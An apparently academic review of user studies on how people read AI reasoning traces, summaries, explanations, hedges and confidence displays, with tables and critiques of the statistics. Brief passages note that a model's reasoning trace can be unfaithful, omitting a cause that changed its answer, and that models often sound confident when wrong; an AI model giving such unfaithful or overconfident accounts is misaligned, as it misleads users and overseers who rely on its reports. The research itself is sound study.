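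The method deletes only one sentence at a time, so it can miss information that is repeated. If two sentences both state the length of a sprint, deleting either one changes nothing, even though the model needs the figure. Someone who chose a sentence with the figures may have been right that the information mattered and still have got the question wrong. The test also identifies what produced the next sentence rather than the final answer. The result matters more to users who read a trace to find out why the model did something than to users checking the arithmetic, who don't need to know why the model decided to go step by step.

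### Unfaithful traces and misread traces

Suppose the remark about volunteering did change the student's list of universities. If the trace was unfaithful and never mentioned the remark, even a careful reader could conclude that the remark had made no difference.

A faithful trace might mention, in one sentence out of fifty, that the volunteer work suggests an interest in historically Black universities. A student who skipped that sentence, or who assumed that a long passage about budget was the full explanation, would reach the same wrong conclusion, even though the information was on the screen this time.

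Anthropic's hint test shows that traces can omit a cause, but it did not measure how well people read them. Levy and colleagues show that people misjudge the links between a trace's sentences. Their study did not measure how often the traces left out something important.

An interface could make a faithful trace more useful by deleting each sentence in turn, rerunning the model and highlighting the sentences whose removal changes the list. For a trace of 50 sentences, this would take 50 extra runs, or several times as many if decoding were random. Mapping the influence of every sentence on every later one, as Levy and colleagues define it, would take 1,176 extra runs.

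Highlighting can't reveal a cause that is missing from the trace, so the student would still have to repeat the request without the remark about volunteering. This test also works when the company shows only a summary or no reasoning at all, whereas the student can't delete sentences from a hidden trace.

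## What people learn from reasoning traces and summaries

Levy and colleagues found that readers often misjudge how one sentence of a trace led to another. A trace may still help readers judge whether an answer is right. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this by giving people problems with an AI system's answers, also showing reasoning to some of them, and comparing how the groups did.

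### Solving problems with a trace or a summary

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A chat window appeared beside each question, and participants had to consult the chatbot at least once before answering. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw a full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot got five of the ten right.

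| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Questions people thought they had right | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The clearest comparison is between the group that saw the summary and the group that saw only the answer, because both used the same model, GPT-5. The summary made people trust the chatbot more but did not improve their scores.

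People who saw the full trace scored lower, but trace length was not the only difference between the groups. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the researchers gave this group a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got five questions right, but gpt-oss-20b's writing style may have affected readers differently. This group also had to press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people time to think first. But a trace often reaches an answer before it ends, so many readers may have known the answer before pressing the button. The experiment shows that this combination of model, trace and button lowered scores. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare a full trace with a summary of the same trace.

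All three groups thought they had about eight questions right, so people in the full-trace group did not notice that they had done worse. They overestimated their scores by 0.70 questions more than the answer-only group did, almost entirely because they got 0.72 fewer questions right.

People were also poor at judging whether each of their answers was right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap did not differ reliably between the groups. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.289 to 0.342. Someone who said "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25.

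Participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest what went wrong. About 35 per cent of the full-trace group and 28 per cent of the summary group used the chatbot as their main source of answers. Only 21 per cent of the full-trace group and 29 per cent of the summary group worked out their own answer before comparing it with the chatbot's. Some people in the full-trace group found the text so long that they asked the chatbot to shorten it, which gave them something like the other group's summary.

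### Judging answers that may be wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers were correct. The problems came from the hard entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers expected participants to be able to follow an explanation but not to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

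The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw its reasoning trace, and a third saw the answers and a summary of the trace. For the other two groups, a second model wrote explanations afterward. The researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong, for one group, and to give reasons for and against the answer for the other.

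Their results include precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these two numbers also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For example, given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people shown the trace would accept about 131, of which 76 (57.9 per cent) would be right and about 55 would be wrong.

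| What people saw | Precision | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the trace raised people's acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2. Their direct count shows no rise for wrong answers, with people accepting 54.0 per cent of them with the trace and 54.2 per cent without it. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. The paper concludes the same about one-sided explanations, which fit that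 description a little better, though they too raised acceptance of correct answers more than wrong ones. The summary had little effect.

All these differences are uncertain because the groups were small, and each judged only about 100 wrong answers. The paper's most hopeful result, the gap between the answer-only group and the group with arguments on both sides, comes to about seven judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 14 percentage points either way. The trace's effect on right answers is larger but would only just exceed its own margin under the same assumption. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real margins are probably wider.

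### Arguments for and against

Only one of the five displays, the two-sided explanation, led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to peer review, in which an editor reads a referee's case for and against a paper before deciding how much to trust the recommendation.

The model that wrote the objections had to produce them even when the answer was right. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 for one part instead of 1, but did not show that DeepSeek-R1 had made any of them. A reader who treated every objection as evidence of an error would reject correct answers too. To benefit, readers have to notice whether an objection identifies an actual error in the solution or only a possible one.

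People made the same share of correct judgements with the two-sided explanation as with the trace. Their sensitivity (d′) was also similar, at about 0.54 with the two-sided explanation and 0.57 with the trace, compared with 0.19 with the answer alone. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with the trace would reject 24 right ones and accept 55 wrong ones, while people with the two-sided explanation would reject 32 right ones and accept 47 wrong ones, so both groups would make 79 mistakes. The two-sided explanation is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would for a drug dose, but these results don't show that it makes people better judges overall than the trace does.

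### When the user knows something the model does not

The exam study's participants mostly depended on the AI. But at work, people often know things that the AI doesn't, such as how a job candidate came across in person. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation in an experiment with 752 people, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

Participants played hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula for the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, and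 others also saw one or several paragraphs of reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. The "trust" in the paper's title refers to this agreement, not to a trust rating. People still used what they knew, and the extra rating greatly improved accuracy in every group. Seeing the reasoning reduced that gain by 2 to 3 points, so "crowds out" describes a partial loss.

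Some of that loss may come from how the researchers calculated the gain, which is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning made decisions slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI was the better judge and following it helped. A group that starts with higher accuracy has a smaller gain even if it ends at the same level.

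The researchers also had a model rewrite the reasoning, because the original text from Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long to use. They asked for a longer version that gave three reasons for the final decision, in the style of someone thinking aloud, and a brief version with a single line of reasoning that ended in a clear decision. Doubts and abandoned ideas, which might have warned readers, were unlikely to remain. The display was therefore closer to the one-sided explanations in the exam study than to DeepSeek-R1's trace.

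### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

A trace can help people catch mistakes only if they notice when the reasoning goes wrong. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a simulated chatbot six factual questions and accept or reject each answer. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot correctly said no, but in one version its reasoning began by placing Miami in California.

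People accepted 94 per cent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 per cent of those with flawed reasoning, so some of them evidently reacted to the flaws. But the answer about Miami was right in both versions, so someone who rejected it because of the remark about California had noticed a real mistake and still made the wrong decision. The experiment shows that bad reasoning makes people more suspicious, but not that it helps them catch wrong answers.

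A single sentence expressing confidence or doubt had a slightly larger effect. Acceptance was 96 per cent when the reasoning ended with a line such as "I am confident in my reasoning", 91 per cent with no such line and 84 per cent when the line expressed doubt. The researchers added these lines to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so the lines did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay, or only when the user clicked a button. Acceptance was 89, 95 and 88 per cent respectively, with no significant difference. With about 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group without reasoning, so it can't support the researchers' statement that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning.

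People notice some flaws in AI reasoning much less often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69 per cent reported an error, and when it included invented details, 66 per cent did. Only 39 per cent did when it left out an important step. When the reasoning had no errors, 16 per cent still reported one. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not clearly change their trust, unlike in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

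The result on missing steps matters for summaries because, if a summariser drops the one doubtful step in a long trace, readers may find nothing to object to in what remains.

### Six ways of laying out the reasoning

Layout might make errors easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats that GPT-5 produced from different prompts. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors in solutions to one problem in all six formats. Some solutions were correct, and the researchers had put a single mistake into each of the others.

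In the table, a false alarm means someone reported an error in a correct solution. The next column gives the share of flawed solutions in which people picked out the step with the mistake.

| Format | False alarms | Mistake located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 | 22% |
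| Most common answer from five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 | 14% |

Plain step-by-step text did best on both error measures. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, led to more than twice as many false alarms, and people located its mistakes much less often. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them check an answer.

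The preferred format beat plain text by only 13 votes to 11, so the contrast between what people preferred and what worked best is less sharp than it sounds. Plain text got the most votes, 16, for making errors easiest to detect, and it did have the best detection results. The series of smaller questions got the most votes for locating errors. It came second on that measure and had the most false alarms.

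The percentages also come from few judgements. Each person judged one solution per format, so each format received at most 50 judgements, counting both correct and flawed solutions. The gap between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent is probably about three people. The comparison between formats is also uneven, because the researchers put mistakes into the factual questions in only two formats, the smaller questions and the template. For the other four, all the flawed solutions came from arithmetic and logic problems, where a mistake may be easier to find.

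People also disagreed about which step mattered most. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and headings and plans did not increase it. A clear structure shows readers where each part of the reasoning begins and ends, but they still have to work out which part the answer depends on.

An interface could show how the steps in a reasoning trace connect. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models label the goal, premises and result of each step and list the earlier steps it used. Users can click on a step to highlight those earlier steps, or correct it and have the model continue from there. People rated this version more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. But the model writes the links itself, so they may not show what influenced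 the answer.

### Who benefits from seeing the reasoning

Visible reasoning usually makes people trust or follow an AI more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that the explanations in ordinary chatbot answers also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, though inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that people followed predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so their accuracy didn't improve.

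The studies disagree about whether traces and explanations help people make better decisions. People shown full traces scored lower on the law-school questions but made correct judgements more often on the exam problems. The type of question can't be the whole reason, because *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used law-school questions and found that explanations by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. People accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (89.2 per cent, up from 62.5) and recovered from more of its wrong ones (47.5 per cent, up from 27.5).

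One possible reason is that the participants differed in how well they could do without the reasoning. The percentages in that study imply that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its predictions would have done better by copying them all, so they stood to gain from following it more. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people who saw only the answers did better than the chatbot, so they stood to lose from following it more. So did the hiring managers once they had information the AI lacked.

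The exam study has some direct evidence for this, because participants said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they knew the answer, they judged the AI correctly 80.0 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 63.6 per cent with the trace. When they said they could not solve the problem, the trace raised correct judgements from 46.7 to 58.9 per cent. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure, but among those who said they could not solve the problem, the trace did slightly better than two-sided explanations (58.9 against 56.7 per cent).

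These subgroups are tiny, and people who knew the answer did about as well with a summary (79.2 per cent) as with the answer alone. The idea also can't explain how the explanations in the 2026 law-school study helped people recover from the AI's wrong predictions, because following the AI more often would not do that. Those explanations must have contained useful information about the questions. A better test would measure people's ability first and then assign the displays at random within each ability level.

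### Easy reading, anchoring and effort

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that when an argument reads smoothly, people take the feeling of clarity as a sign that they understand the problem themselves. Psychologists call this a fluency effect. As evidence, the researchers report a statistical analysis in which people who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more. This held when the researchers controlled for trust, but trust had no clear link to overestimation when they controlled for enjoyment.

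This is weak support because the questionnaire items measured interest and novelty, not how easily the text read. People answered them after the task, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy the session more. Enjoyment also accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. Lim and colleagues' results point the other way, since the format people found easiest to understand was also the one in which they checked errors best. A direct test would vary only how smoothly a trace reads, keeping its content and length the same.

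The exam study shows that feeling helped by a trace is a poor sign of having judged the answer correctly. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 55.8 per cent of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 35.6 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 66.7 per cent of the time. But people may call a trace unhelpful because they have already spotted a mistake in it.

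Another possible cause is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and don't move far enough from it. Chen, Gao and Liang think they ruled this out because their participants decided alone before seeing the AI's advice. The comparison group supports this, since it saw the same recommendations but agreed with the AI less. A pull from the recommendation alone would have affected everyone equally. Anchoring could still have played a part in the law-school study, where people did not have to commit to an answer before reading the trace.

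The role of effort is less clear, partly because researchers draw different predictions from the same 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues cite it for the idea that explanations should reduce over-reliance when they take effort to read. Lim and colleagues cite it for the idea that people check an answer only when checking is easy. If so, a long trace would lead many people to give up and accept the answer, which fits the comments about its length. But people with the full trace did not report a significantly higher workload than the others (45 on a 100-point scale, versus 44 for the answer alone and 46 for the summary).

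The time people spent also doesn't show whether they checked the reasoning. The law-school sessions averaged 43 minutes with the answer alone, 51 with the full trace and 59 with the summary, but people who saw a trace or summary also had to answer extra questions after each problem. In the study of persuasive explanations, people took longer to decide but were no more accurate. They may have spent the extra time following the argument rather than checking it.

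In the hiring experiment, several paragraphs of reasoning raised agreement no more than one paragraph did, so the presence of reasons may matter more than their length. None of the five main experiments here included empty explanations like those in Eiband and colleagues' diet app, so they can't show how much of the extra trust depended on the content of the reasoning.

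## Displays of uncertainty

Someone who can't follow a reasoning trace may still want to know how likely the answer is to be right. An interface can show a percentage, add a phrase such as "I'm not sure", shade doubtful words or put several answers side by side. All of these need a way to measure uncertainty, and different methods can give different results for the same answer.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

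Suppose the student asks when applications to one university close, and the chatbot replies "1 February". The product could get a numerical confidence estimate for that answer from token probabilities, repeated samples, the model's own estimate or a probe.

The model computes token probabilities anyway, and they are easiest to use when there are few possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) rescaled the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to 1. For short answers, it gave the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

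Software can also calculate a figure for each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's tokens. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, then

uncertainty = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.26.

In repeated sampling, the product runs the same question through the model perhaps 20 times with random decoding and counts how many replies give the same date. This takes about 20 times as much computation, and someone has to decide which replies count as the same.

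The product can also have the model state its confidence as a number. The model generates that number like any other text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect learned rhetoric instead of internal uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that such statements are less accurate than figures based on token probabilities. Finally, researchers can train a probe on the activations behind right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues also cite Azaria and Mitchell, who found that a model's internal state could be used to distinguish true statements from lies.

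A token probability measures how likely the model was to write particular words. Suppose a model gives the same date in two formats, beginning half its replies with "February" and nearly all the rest with "1". The first token has a probability of about 50 per cent, yet 19 of 20 sampled replies agree on the date, and the model might state its confidence as 95 per cent. The low token probability comes from the choice of word order and doesn't measure how uncertain the model is about the date.

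If a university changes its deadline after a model is trained, the model could give the old date every time, with high probability and high stated confidence. Repeated samples measure consistency, so they can't expose a mistake that the model always makes. A probe might miss it too, because the activations may contain no sign that the date has changed.

### Calibration and telling answers apart

A confidence figure is calibrated if answers labelled 90 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

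ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. The other two terms are the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The table shows the calculation for 100 answers from an imaginary chatbot.

| Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
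| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.12, and all of it comes from the first group, where the chatbot is overconfident. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the ECE would be the same if the first group's label were 50 per cent and the chatbot were underconfident.

A designer could reduce the error to zero by changing the first label from 90 to 70 per cent, but the higher group would still contain 18 wrong answers and the lower group 24 right ones. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

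The example has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which make 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher label in 672 pairs, and the labels are equal in 1,140. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is (672 + 570) ÷ 2,244, or 0.55, both before and after the correction.

Even a confidence figure that separates answers fairly well may not change what a user should do. If the labels are 70 and 60 per cent, every answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so a user with no other source of information would do best to accept all 100, as they would without the labels. The lower label is useful only if the user can find a better answer elsewhere.

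### Confidence scores and people's decisions

The same obstacle appeared in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), in which 72 people predicted whether Americans in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then decided whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated, and the 40 cases were spread evenly across scores from 50 to 100 per cent.

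People switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level when they saw no confidence scores, but much more often above 80 per cent confidence when the scores were shown. The pattern was the same for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction.

But the confidence scores did not make people's final decisions more accurate. People were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. People had usually made the same prediction already when the AI was confident, and the AI was still more accurate than they were when its confidence was lowest. They could have matched the AI's accuracy by copying every prediction and ignoring the scores.

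Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would help more if people knew things the AI did not. They gave some participants one fact the AI lacked, the marital status of the person being assessed, but this made no significant difference. However, the AI was only one percentage point less accurate without that fact, so knowing it gave participants little advantage.

Other work also suggests that a confidence score has limited influence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, confidence did not strongly predict when people switched answers, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had seen had more effect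 on whether they accepted those answers.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's confidence averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale. In all three groups, people felt more confident when the AI was more certain.

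### What people infer from the text

Many chatbots show no confidence figure, so users have to judge how reliable an answer is from its text. In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three language models and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered between 50 and 63 per cent of them correctly. The table compares the AUC of the models' confidence, which participants could not see, with the AUC of their estimates.

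| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the text. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

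In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right rose with the certainty of the phrase. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

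The researchers had paired phrases and answers without regard to the model's confidence. To simulate a better display, they kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. Estimates based on these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on the models' default explanations.

Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved people's beliefs about the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. However, no participant used a display in which the phrases always matched the model's confidence. People who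 learned from experience that "I am not sure" was a reliable warning might have responded to it more strongly.

### Hedges in the answer

Verbal hedges fit naturally into a reply but are less exact than percentages. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people converted 14 expressions of uncertainty into numbers. The expressions appeared in statements that nobody could check, to keep people's own beliefs from affecting the numbers. More confident phrases received higher numbers on average, but that doesn't show whether two particular readers interpret a phrase the same way.

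Models may also leave hedges out. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident-sounding answers were wrong. One possible cause is that developers train models on human preferences, and the people who compared texts for this purpose were biased against those that expressed uncertainty.

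*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect users. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could all search the internet. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, while a fourth group had no AI. In one of the three groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". In another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but".

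| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

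First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and raised their accuracy, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The general hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also reduced people's confidence in the AI's answers and their willingness to use it, but not their rating of how trustworthy it was. A company that adds these hedges could therefore lose users, even though the hedges help users make more accurate decisions.

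The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. Even when a wrong answer carried no hedge, this group was correct more often than the group that never saw hedges (43.6 per cent compared with 33.0), which suggests that seeing some hedges made people more careful in general.

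Random hedges would be much less useful with a more accurate AI. In the general-hedge group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same and the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, hedging every answer would lower people's accuracy by about 9 points, while hedging only the wrong answers would raise it by about 1.5. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another experiment in which hedging reduced people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy.

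More than half of the participants who saw hedges thought that the system could not answer the question properly. A few thought the hedge had another purpose, such as avoiding legal responsibility or making the system seem human. Users who believe a hedge serves such a purpose have less reason to check the answer.

### Highlighted words and steps

Highlighting can show the user which parts of a reply to check, if it marks the right words, while a hedge at the start of the reply can't. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight, in a study of 30 programmers who had to correct Python code written by Codex, an early coding model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the least probable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers were most likely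 to change. The researchers made the two kinds of highlighting cover almost the same number of characters.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

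Highlighting tokens by their probability had no benefit. When a model names a new variable, many names would work, so each one has a low probability even though it would be correct. In one task, these highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return". The other method highlighted only an unwanted "0", and deleting it was enough to make the code pass every test.

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, although the differences in accuracy could have been due to chance. The comparison favours the edit-based method because the researchers based its highlights on corrections that nine other programmers had made to the same code. For a new program, a tool would have to predict the edits. The experiment shows how much good highlights might help, but it does not show that a tool can generate them.

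Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail in a medical quiz with 192 people, none of whom had a medical job. Each person answered eight questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The second group saw a bar for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer with a number for each claim, and the fourth saw improbable words shaded red.

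| | No display | Whole answer | Claims | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right (from 82.7 to 88.6 per cent) and when it was wrong (from 51.7 to 57.3 per cent), so they got no better at choosing which answers to accept. One possible reason for the increased agreement is that most words in fluent text are probable, so little of the text is shaded red, which may reassure readers.

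The diagram made people check answers less. Those who saw it clicked on a link for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for those with no display, and they searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside help. But they were no more accurate than those with no display, so the diagram was not a better guide than the sources it replaced.

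The study can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and method. The bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence, while the shading used token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, which makes the comparison realistic.

### Sources and inconsistencies

Links to sources give users a way to check an answer, though they don't reveal the model's uncertainty. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it provided links.

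Links reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations did not. Links also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, so links improved decisions whether the answer was right or wrong. Both links and explanations made people more confident in their own answers, so a study that measured only confidence would not have detected the difference.

The evidence that contradictions in an explanation make people less likely to accept wrong answers comes from only three texts. Of the experiment's 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contained contradictions that had arisen naturally, and the researchers planted none. An interface could point out such contradictions, which users may otherwise miss, but the experiment didn't test that.

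### Several outputs side by side

A product that samples a model repeatedly can show the replies instead of a percentage for how much they agree. For example, a student would see that 12 replies gave 1 February and eight gave 15 January, which suggests what to check. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Swoopes and colleagues in which seeing a single response encouraged undue trust, while seeing several helped people understand that a model's output varies.

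Reading dozens of replies is tiring, so Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which merges them into a graph. Each reply is a path from left to right. Paths join where replies use the same or similar words and split where they differ. If the subject of all 20 invented biographies is named Elara, the name appears once, in large type, with many paths running through it.

Three experiments compared the graph with a plain list. Participants acted as game designers and examined descriptions of monsters and places.

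| Task | Participants | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets is more varied | 47 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set | 44 | List | 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets | 40 | List | 10 points |

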